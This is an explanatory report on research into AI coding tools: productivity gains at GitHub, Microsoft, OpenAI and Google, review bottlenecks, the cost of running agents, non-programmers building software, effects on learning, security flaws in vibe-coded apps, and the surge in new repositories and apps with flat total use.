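Docker also makes the shrinkage harder to interpret. Its effects in the first table shrink in much the same way as autocomplete's. Putting Docker's 183% into the formula gives 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% for the later steps, while the measured values are 68%, 23%, 22%, 4% and 12%. The model may be right about tools in general, with anything that helps people write more code meeting the same bottlenecks. Or lines may always jump more than releases when people begin a burst of work, whatever tool they adopt. The comparison can't settle this for autocomplete.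 Supervised agents have much larger effects than Docker on commits, pull requests and repositories, but on releases the difference between 20% and 12% is small enough to be chance.

The release figure is hard to interpret. A percentage change can be calculated only for developers whose projects had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, and only 2,800 of the 17,300 Claude Code adopters met that condition. The 741% for lines and the 20% for releases therefore describe largely different groups of developers. The 20% excludes anyone who shipped a first release with an agent's help, so it is probably too low. The measure also credits developers with releases by any project they committed to in the previous 12 weeks, whoever published them. A developer who uses an agent to contribute to more projects will appear to release more, even if none of those projects ships faster.

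A count of releases also doesn't capture what is in them. A project that publishes a version every month will do so whether the version contains five changes or fifteen. Some of the missing output may therefore be in bigger releases, where only a measure of quality or usefulness would detect it. The study did not measure quality directly, but it found that new apps multiplied in app stores while total use did not. This suggests that the hidden gains are not large, at least for consumer software.

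Choosing matches from a year earlier removes seasonal patterns but not the effects of anything that changed for all developers between the two years. The study includes only adopters who had committed code at least 11 weeks before they took up a tool, and it excludes products such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who are not developers. The results therefore concern people who were already programming.

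### Inside companies

The data cover only public repositories. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 show that the study's method found 24% of the people who used autonomous agents, and the rest used them only on private code. Among the people it found, 73% of use was public, so the data on them are fairly complete. The other three-quarters may behave differently, since much private code belongs to companies with paid reviewers and fixed procedures.

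Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. They estimated the effects of AI tools by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. Assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but only part of each gain reached the firm's software output. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update that covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and runs to August 2026, five months beyond the GitHub data.

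Chen and Stratton also observed a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Demirer and colleagues could only infer a bottleneck from how the gains shrank from step to step. The extra revisions also suggest that the problem is partly the code itself, since a shortage of reviewers' time would make changes wait longer but would not obviously cause more of them to need rework. Chen and Stratton therefore let AI change the quality of code as well as its quantity in their own model. Under that assumption, better AI could ease the review bottleneck by producing changes that need less correction, even if it took over none of the reviewing.

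### Which steps still need people

In a June 2026 blog review of the paper, a computer scientist doubts that software moves along a production line, since one commit may change fifty files. The reviewer prefers a simpler calculation, which gives a looser limit. It uses Amdahl's law, the computer engineering rule that speeding up part of a job can save at most the time that part used to take. If autocomplete multiplies commits by 1.36 and releases by 1.10, the law implies that AI speeds up about 35% of the whole job. The figures for supervised agents give 32%. If the other 65% stays as it is, output cannot rise by more than about 54%.

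The review finds nearly the same share, 36%, for autonomous agents and takes this as a sign that the limit holds across all three generations. But the 36% figure uses the combined 1.3-fold rise in releases, which contains no measured contribution from autonomous agents, so only two estimates support the claim that the limit is stable. The calculation also treats more commits as if they were faster work on the same commits. Even so, 35% is plausible, because it falls between the 11% to 29% of the week that developers report spending on writing code and the larger share that includes debugging and testing.

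Both limits assume that people keep doing the later steps at the old speed. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI tools take on more of those steps. Demirer told Eastwood, in the MIT business school article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some of the remaining bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI is not yet good at. He expects AI to ease bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. People would remain the source of such knowledge for longer, as when one of METR's participants knew why an odd line of code had to stay.

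Demirer suggests that companies use smaller teams and move the people this frees to merging, releasing and maintaining software. An open-source project can't do this, because an agent saves time for whoever sent the pull request, and a maintainer can't reassign that person to review.

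## Coding agents inside Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

Most users of GitHub's autonomous agent work only on private code, which their employers can track but studies of public repositories can't. A company knows who had access to a tool, which days they used it and what they merged, so it doesn't have to infer adoption from configuration files. But Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all sell coding tools, so each has a stake in its own figures.

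### Autocomplete at three companies

The 26% gain in completed tasks that Cui and colleagues measured dates from the autocomplete period. Microsoft began its experiment in September 2022, Accenture in July 2023, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer that autumn, each to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Microsoft and Accenture gave Copilot to a random group of their developers and withheld it from the rest for months. The manufacturer invited everyone to use it, but on randomised dates. The combined analysis counts each pull request as one completed task.

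At the time, companies had to persuade developers to use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails five months later raised that to 42.5%. Soon afterwards, the uninvited developers were also asking for access, and Microsoft ended the experiment.

The 26% is the estimated gain among people who used Copilot, calculated from the smaller difference between everyone invited to use it and everyone not invited. If an invited group finishes 10% more tasks and only 40% of its members used the tool, those members must have gained about 25%. Scaling up the difference also scales up the noise, which helps explain why the estimate is so imprecise. At Microsoft, recent hires and junior developers showed clear gains, while senior and long-serving developers did not.

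### Microsoft's command-line agents

Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their code editors for years before their use of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, grew rapidly in January 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study by Microsoft employees, followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers until the end of April.

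Among software engineers who were free to try Copilot CLI, the strongest predictor of uptake was whether their colleagues used it. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it that week were about three times as high as with no such colleagues. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's manager used it. People may copy their colleagues, or similar people may work together, and the data can't separate the two. Engineers who already used Copilot heavily in their editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to stick with it, probably because they had something familiar to go back to. Junior engineers were slightly less likely than mid-level ones to try it, and years at the company made almost no difference.

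To estimate the effect on output, the study compared engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January, and had recently been merging code, with colleagues who never used either one. It sorted these colleagues at random into ten groups and fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data, relating the adopters' daily merged pull requests to those of each group. It then used the model and the groups' output after 5 January to predict what the adopters would have merged without the agents.

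The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. A check using a false rollout date three months early, 6 October 2025, gave an estimated change of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so there was no sign that the two groups were already diverging.

That check can't detect a difference that began in January. The comparison group contains only people who had not used either agent by the end of the study, when many of their colleagues had. If some of them didn't use the agents because they were moving to work that involved less coding, their output would have fallen for that reason, and the 24% would be too high.

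Another analysis avoids this problem by comparing different weeks for the same engineer. Compared with weeks when they used no agent, engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more. But someone who spends a week in meetings will neither run an agent nor merge much, so part of this pattern would appear even if the agents had no effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat it only as an association.

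The 24% gain is far below the 65% rise in pull requests that Demirer and colleagues found among public GitHub users of supervised agents, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft counted merged pull requests, which a reviewer had approved, and its engineers already had an agent in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding another kind of agent. It is probably the better guide to what a large software company can expect from such a rollout, though the study did not measure the quality of the extra code.

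Microsoft's commercial interest is clearest in the comparison of the tools. Engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. On public GitHub the order was reversed, with Claude Code far ahead of Copilot's supervised agent. Microsoft sells Copilot but buys Claude Code from Anthropic. Shortly after the study period, it told most engineers that their Claude Code licences would end and that they should switch to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report no explicit pressure but accept that their position may have shaped the work. They suggest that engineers used the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits the way Microsoft works. Either explanation would make the ranking a poor guide to how the tools compare elsewhere.

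### Research work at OpenAI and Google

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour by OpenAI's researchers, a group that includes people who build its research infrastructure. Running time is a weak indication of how much the agents got done.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), covers agents' success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the main results. Among delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching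 training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. As people learn what agents are good at, they may delegate more of that work, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. They may also have become more ambitious, which would lower it. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, so the doubling since March can't be attributed entirely to better models. In the September figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so needing help did not mean a task had failed.

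OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, each does the work of about 1.7 people. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR's survey respondents gave for the value of their work. The question was hypothetical, though, and no team had to make the trade.

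OpenAI benefits from reporting high numbers because it sells these agents and says it has met its public promise of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It also argues that the law should require AI companies to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, and publishing its own figures supports that argument.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research but has not significantly sped it up from end to end. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's interest is less straightforward because its conclusion comes from an assessment of the risk of losing control of AI, where a big speed-up would have been bad news.

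A month later, speaking to a different audience, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. His statement and the earlier one can both be true if bottlenecks remain elsewhere in the research. But each statement suited its audience, and the 88% figure deserves more weight than either because it is at least a count.

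Google's 88% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more independent. Google counts code changes of every size, and may count a change as steered if a person gives a single instruction partway through. OpenAI counts only delegated tasks within one band of difficulty.

### What the agents cost to run

Autocomplete came with a modest subscription, so its cost hardly mattered when weighed against its benefits. But companies often pay for agents by the token, a chunk of text (usually part of a word) that a model reads or writes. An agent can call the model five to thirty times for one task, resending the accumulated conversation and code each time. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, cites research in which coding agents used about a thousand times as many tokens as a chat, and in which the same model's token use on the same task could vary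 thirtyfold between runs.

At OpenAI the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less than that. Ordinary companies spend far less. El-Ramly quotes an Anthropic figure of about $13 per developer per day of Claude Code use, although Anthropic has an interest in making its product look cheap. In a forecast by the research company Gartner, nearly a quarter of technology leaders reported spending $200 to $500 a month per developer, and about 6% reported spending more than $2,000.

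El-Ramly proposes a model for estimating such costs in advance. It has three parts:

total cost = AI model + human oversight + infrastructure

The cost of the AI model is the number of tokens times their price, multiplied by a revision factor and a context factor. The revision factor is 1 + *r* × *n*, where *r* is the share of the agent's outputs that someone rejects and *n* is the average number of extra attempts after a rejection. The context factor rises as a project goes on and the agent carries more history from step to step. The cost of human oversight is the hours spent reviewing, plus *r* times the hours of rework per rejected output, all multiplied by the reviewer's hourly cost. Infrastructure includes the machines on which agents run their code. El-Ramly has not yet tested the cost model on real projects and leaves most of its constants blank, so it is useful mainly as a list of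 what to count.

The following example is invented, though some of the inputs are real. A developer costs $150 an hour, the rate METR used in its first trial, and has a task that takes three hours by hand. The agent reads 3 million tokens and writes 1 million, which is El-Ramly's rough starting point. Tokens cost $2 per million read and $10 per million written, a list price from summer 2026. The agent fails 54% of the time, based on OpenAI's 46% success rate, and each failure takes 1.5 more attempts and an hour of the developer's time. The revision factor is therefore 1 + 0.54 × 1.5, or 1.81. The context factor stays at 1.

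| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3 hours × $150 | $450 |
| AI model | (3 × $2 + 1 × $10) × 1.81 | $29 |
| Review | 0.5 hours × $150 | $75 |
| Rework | 0.54 × 1 hour × $150 | $81 |
| Infrastructure | assumed | $2 |
| With the agent | | $187 |

The developer spends just over one hour instead of three. The time saved is worth $294 and the computing costs $31, so the company saves a net $263.

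If the agent used ten times as many tokens, which is well within the thirtyfold spread, the model would cost $290, the total would be $448, and there would be no gain. The developer would still save the same two hours, so a study that measured only developers' time would report the same benefit in both cases. Lower pay also shrinks the gain. For a developer who costs $30 an hour, the original version of the task saves only $28, and doubling the tokens is enough to eliminate that saving.

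OpenAI's agents cost $2,400 a day per researcher at list prices, which equals 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. To justify that cost, a researcher with an eight-hour day would have to do what used to take 24 hours, and all of that work would have to be worth doing. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than $150 an hour, so the gain needed is probably smaller. At $150 an hour, someone spending $13 a day on agents needs to save only about five minutes.

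AI prices are falling quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling five- to tenfold a year. Spending can still rise if people use more tokens or move to more expensive models, and both may have happened at OpenAI. The value of the median researcher's use there grew by 62% between September and October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that such growth has lately been the norm at the company.

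Gartner projects that by 2028 AI coding will cost companies more than the average developer's salary. For that to happen, token use at other companies would have to grow faster than prices fall, as it has at OpenAI, which produces its own tokens and doesn't charge its researchers for them.

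## Programmers working outside their training, and people with none

The developer in the cost example above could have done the task by hand in three hours, but agents also let people attempt programs they could not have written themselves. A Python programmer can produce an app in Swift, a language used for iPhone apps, and a teacher who has never programmed can produce a website. Getting such a program to run takes much less skill than it used to. The evidence is less encouraging on the separate skills of judging whether the program is correct, keeping it secure and repairing it later.

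### A model of delegation

Knowing one programming language well doesn't make someone productive in another. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, model a developer deciding whether to take on a project in an unfamiliar language. Autocomplete and chatbots help in proportion to what the developer already knows, because the developer has to read each suggestion and fit it in. An agent does part of the work itself. Leaving aside the terms for risk, the model gives the net value of a project done with an agent as

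value = *ω* + (1 − *λ*) · *s* · *μ* + *λ* · *a* · *z* − *κ* − *r* − *b*

Here *ω* is the project's value, *b* is the cost of getting started in the language, and *s* · *μ* is the contribution of the developer's own skill in that language. The agent does a share *λ* of the work. Its contribution is its competence, *z*, multiplied by *a*, the developer's general ability to specify a task, break it down and check the result. Checking costs *κ* and running the agent costs *r*.

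Suppose that getting started costs $1,000 and the developer's slight knowledge of the language is worth $100. Working alone, the developer would take on the project only if it were worth more than $900. If an agent does 80% of the work, with *a* · *z* worth $1,000, checking costing $200 and computing costing $100, the threshold falls to $480. Projects worth between $480 and $900, a range Quispe and Xu call the activation band, now get done only because of the agent. For a developer who is a quarter as good at specifying and checking, and whose checks cost $400, the threshold with the agent would be $1,280, so that developer is better off without it.

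The model therefore assumes that general ability still matters. Quispe and Xu's data can show whether developers moved into new languages, but not whether this assumption is right.

### New languages among Claude Code users

Claude Code adds a line to its commits that names Claude as a co-author. Quispe and Xu found 7.8 million such commits and treated each developer's first one as the date of adoption. They followed 5,346 developers, who had each made at least five commits with Claude, from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the 2,813 who adopted between April and September 2025 with the 2,533 who adopted later, using only the months before the later group adopted it. They left out anyone who had visibly used a rival agent first. GitHub doesn't record the language of a commit, so they inferred it from the 57 million files the developers had changed.

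| Change relative to developers who had not yet adopted | Adoption month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages used that month | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| The same, leaving out Claude's commits | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Languages used for the first time | +1.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
| The same, leaving out Claude's commits | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Much of the first figure probably comes from comparing an active month with an average that includes inactive ones. Before adoption these developers averaged 0.9 languages a month, but that average counts every month without public work as zero. In months when they used any programming language, they averaged 2.9. The adoption month always contains at least one commit, and its average is roughly 3.4. The comparison doesn't explain the whole increase, because developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months still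 added 2.1 languages.

Quispe and Xu also gave every developer a false adoption date, a year before the real one, and found no effect. This makes it unlikely that adopters were already branching out, but the most serious problem remains: people choose when to adopt. Someone who decides to write a program in Rust may install Claude Code because they don't know Rust. The agent has widened what they can do if they would otherwise have dropped the idea, but it has only saved them time if they would have struggled through without it. The data can't distinguish these cases, and Quispe and Xu describe their results as associations.

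Developers who had used few languages began two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had used many. In the more active half of the sample, the two groups began 0.98 and 0.30 new languages. This fits the model, since specialists have more languages left to try. The result means little for the less active half, whose public record is so thin that almost any language looks new.

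Quispe and Xu measured which languages developers published work in, and they do not claim that anyone learned to write Rust unaided. The second row of the table is weak evidence that some did learn something, but people can remove the line crediting Claude as co-author, so some of those commits may also contain Claude's work.

### Gains by activity and experience

In the large GitHub study, Demirer and colleagues divided developers into quarters by how many commits they had made before adopting a tool. The table shows the rise in weekly commits.

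| Earlier activity | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents (their own commits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

The least active quarter of supervised-agent users had been making 0.4 commits a week, so a 217% rise is less than one extra commit a week. The most active quarter had been making about 21, so a 62% rise would be 13 extra, though the true figure is lower because the very busiest developers gained least. Low activity on public GitHub also doesn't necessarily mean low skill, since an expert may do nearly all their work in private. The company experiments with autocomplete, in which junior developers gained more clearly than senior ones, are better evidence that less experienced people benefit more.

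*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 studies published up to 2025. It found no clear difference in AI's effect between students and experienced developers, though it had too few studies to rule one out. The average effect on productivity was 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.58), so a typical person with AI did better than about 63% of people without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open source, and the last two could easily be zero. This matches the contrast between the web-server exercise, where AI helped a great deal, and METR's first trial on large, familiar projects.

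The pooled effect did not grow as newer studies came in, and Maier and colleagues suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. But few of the studies they pooled tested agents, and the jump in commits after Opus 4.5 suggests that better models are the main source.

### Learning with AI help

Anyone new to a language or library can use AI to learn it or to avoid learning it. In the meta-analysis, programming students who had AI during their courses scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 0.76 higher when they could also use AI in the exam, and 0.06 lower, effectively no difference, when they could not.

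Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested working programmers instead of students. They asked 52 people to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because people working by hand had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

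Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

- Four people had it write everything. They finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39%.
- Four asked it again and again to fix or check their code. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%.
- Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI.

These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so the more curious may have asked better questions. Random assignment supports only the overall gap of 17 points, and the quiz was taken minutes after the work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because using an agent takes less thought, but they did not test this.

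Records of practice over several years show a similar but weaker result. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain in rating. There was no clear link among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the elite users practised with AI while others let it do the practice for them. Alternatively, the elite users may have solved more problems at the first attempt because they were skilled.

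### People without programming training

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model inferred from each transcript the person's occupation, how well they understood the task and whether they succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, required hard evidence such as passing tests or the person's confirmation. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else. On a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%.

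"Everyone else" includes scientists, analysts and others who may have programmed for years, and all of them had chosen to use a coding agent, so the gap between a professional and a complete beginner is probably wider than five points.

Understanding the task mattered more than occupation. People rated as novices at their task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or above. In sessions where something went wrong, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert, even with no knowledge of Python. But the model based its rating partly on whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

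Individual cases show that complete beginners can finish something useful. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a Romanian educator with no background in software development who, working entirely in Romanian, wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the app from it, tested the result and got the faults corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, and the educator, who co-authored the study, was already skilled with software in general.

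Beginners often get stuck when the program breaks. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed vibe coding in which one person pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the tool. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals who vibe code. All three groups held similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never did were non-developers. Warning beginners about the risks may therefore do little, since they know the code may be faulty but can't tell where.

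Knowledge of computing helps even people who never see the code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build small web apps only by writing prompts. Results correlated at 0.39 with scores on a computer science test and at 0.29 with writing skill. The link with computer science remained after they allowed for general reasoning ability, but the computer science scores accounted for only about 15% of the differences between students' results.

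### Security faults in finished apps

A person can see whether an app does what they asked, but normal use won't show them a missing security check. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined how often such apps have security flaws. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source programs in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, had made the first commit and written at least 90% of the code. Half took no more than about eight days to build. Roughly one in nine was live on the internet, and the researchers audited a random sample of 200 of the live web apps.

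They found 1,186 exploitable faults in 182 of the 200 apps, and rated two-thirds of the faults high or critical in severity. In 64% of the apps, visitors could see or change things that should have been off limits. In 54%, attackers could insert commands because the app didn't screen what visitors typed. About half had faulty login checks.

One app went live without password checking, with only a note in its code to add it later, so anyone who entered a registered email address could log in. In another, the agent restricted access to the new parts of the app but left 11 older entry points open. In a third project, the agent followed instructions to hide a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher. A professional would probably have spotted all three problems in review.

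The 91% figure shows that apps built this way reach the public with serious faults. It isn't a failure rate for non-programmers, because Deng and colleagues did not establish who built the apps and there is no comparison with human-written ones. The people whose data leaks usually had no part in deciding whether to check the code. Better prompts and agents set up with security in mind reduced the faults but did not eliminate them.

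### Whether the tools replace skill or reward it

One argument that AI can replace programming skill is that it now makes most of the technical decisions. In the Claude sessions Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but Claude made about 80% of those on how to do it. Each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven points of software workers', and managers did slightly better than software workers. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, which suggests that debugging, where beginners get stuck, is becoming a smaller part of the work.

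Even the checking may not need a skilled person for much longer. AI agents did most of the work in Deng and colleagues' audit. They proposed the faults, and after duplicates were removed, another agent tested the 2,125 suspected faults and discarded 838. The researchers then rejected only 101 of the remaining 1,287. The audit used about 14 million tokens per app, which would cost roughly $30 at the earlier example's price of $2 per million. A service like Lovable could run such an audit before every launch, so its customers would not need to understand access control.

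The argument that the tools reward skill rests on skilled users getting more out of the same agent. In Anthropic's data, an expert's typical instruction led the agent to take 12 actions and write 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into problems. If the agent's output is multiplied by the user's ability, as in Quispe and Xu's model, each improvement in agents gives more able users a larger gain. But most of the measured advantage is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the problem helps nearly as much as mastery.

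The evidence that agents can replace programmers' expertise is strongest for knowledge of particular languages, which agents can now largely supply, and weaker for judgement. If agents were replacing what software workers know, the gap between those workers and people in other occupations should have narrowed as models improved. Both groups got better over the seven months of Anthropic's records, but the gap stayed at about five points. The records end in April 2026, and users have had stronger models since.

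## The surge of new apps and repositories

Agents let programmers attempt more projects and let other people build software for the first time, and the number of new repositories and apps has risen. In the summer of 2026 people created about 24 million repositories a month on GitHub, more than twice as many as a year earlier. By April developers were publishing about 100,000 new apps a month for Apple's iOS, two to three times the rate of previous years. But the new apps together get no more use than the smaller number released before them.

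### What GitHub's totals count

The most dramatic growth figures come from a change in counting. Willison (2026) quotes an April post by Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, who put commits at 1 billion in 2025 and 275 million a week by spring 2026, which implies a fourteenfold rise in the annual rate. The 1 billion is close to the 986 million commits in GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, a figure from the company's annual report for that year.

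The newest annual report, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), gives a far higher baseline. It counts 34.3 billion commits in the year to 30 September 2026, 2.7 times the 12.9 billion of the year before (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). GitHub recalculated its earlier totals for pushes (uploads of one or more commits) to match its current definitions (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026), and it presumably did the same for commits.

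Even the figures from 2026 aren't comparable with one another. GitHub (2026) reported in April that monthly commits had peaked at 1.4 billion. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) put them at 2.9 billion, and the count for September was 7.38 billion. If every month from October to April had reached 1.4 billion, and every month from May to August 2.9 billion, those eleven months would add up to about 21 billion commits, but the annual total requires almost 27 billion from them. GitHub therefore seems to have changed what it counts, so the jump between August and September is not good evidence that activity more than doubled in a few weeks.

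Merged pull requests and new repositories give a steadier picture. The table's 2025 figure for merged pull requests is a monthly average for the year to August 2025, from It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025). The 2025 figure for repositories is converted from GitHub's rate of 230 new repositories a minute.

| Per month | 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
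|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 43 million | 90 million | 130 million |
| New repositories | 10 million | 20 million | 24 million |

Merged pull requests tripled and new repositories grew about 2.4-fold, so here too whole projects increased less than individual changes. The growth has continued since. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reported in late October that merged pull requests had risen fourfold in a year.

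Demirer and colleagues counted merged pull requests and new repositories on public GitHub from 2019 to early 2026. Both rose in a nearly straight line until the end of 2024 and then climbed well above that trend, pull requests more steeply than repositories. The change coincided with the spread of Claude Code, which by early 2026 had signed or written more than 5% of all public commits. The true share of AI-assisted commits must be higher, since developers often commit an agent's work under their own names.

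In September 2026 agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of all pull requests, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests, about six times March's 18 million. These figures imply that pull requests without a detectable agent also rose, from roughly 90 million in March to around 150 million in September. GitHub can't detect every agent, so some of those 150 million are agents' work too, but the surge clearly extends beyond the pull requests that agents visibly started.

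In a shared project, a merged pull request is still fairly good evidence that a second person agreed to the change. But the sole owner of a repository can merge an agent's pull request without reading it. As more activity comes from people working alone with agents, the number of merged pull requests becomes a weaker sign that anyone has checked the work.

In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold to handle the growth. By February it had decided to design for thirty times its scale at that point, mainly because the use of agents had accelerated sharply since the second half of December. It added 4 million processor cores between January and late October. On 17 August, during that expansion, a component in one data centre could not handle a new peak in traffic, and the resulting outage lasted nearly eight hours. According to the company's figures at the time, commits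 had doubled since April. At that pace, they would rise thirtyfold in about a year and a half.

The thirtyfold target is a forecast of load, however, and load can grow faster than software. A single pull request triggers automatic tests, searches, notifications and database queries, and an agent that keeps retrying a change triggers them again each time. Daigle's figures for GitHub Actions, the service that runs those tests, are closer to a measure of work done. Usage rose from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in early April 2026, about as fast as merged pull requests grew over that period.

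### New apps in four stores

Most repositories never become products, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where users get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play for Android phones, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

On iOS, developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025. The number then climbed, accelerating as the models improved, and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android releases had been falling for years, from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, but have since recovered to about 60,000. Google removes many more apps than the other stores do, which makes its data noisier.

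The number of new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The growth began in 2024, before agents arrived. Extensions are small programs, so autocomplete and chatbots may have been enough to speed up their production. SourceForge shows no acceleration, perhaps because its developers use AI less.

The researchers then added up the use that each month's new apps attracted, counting the first three months after each app appeared. They counted installs for Google and Chrome, and ratings for iOS because Apple doesn't publish installs. They worked from repeated snapshots of each store, because a single list would omit apps that had since disappeared and make apps from earlier months look less popular than they were. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, many of which come pre-installed on phones.

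The number of new apps released each month rose, but their total ratings and downloads did not, which suggests that the additional apps were not finding users. Ratings on iOS and downloads on Android were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Chrome downloads fell quickly, though they had already been falling. The share of new apps with almost no audience rose in all three stores.

| Store | "Almost no audience" means | Share at the start of 2025 | Share after the rise |
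|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | fewer than 10 ratings | 79% | 86% |
| Chrome | fewer than 10 downloads | 18% | 31% |
| Android | no more than 100 downloads | not stated | slightly higher |

Demirer and colleagues conclude from the flat totals that there has been neither a wave of hits nor a large "long tail", in which thousands of niche apps each please a few people and together add up to a lot of use. They also reject the remaining explanation, better matching. People have limited time for apps, so someone might swap a general budgeting app for one that suits freelancers in Portugal, and be better off without using apps any more than before. But then the new apps would reach at least a modest audience, and a growing share of them don't.

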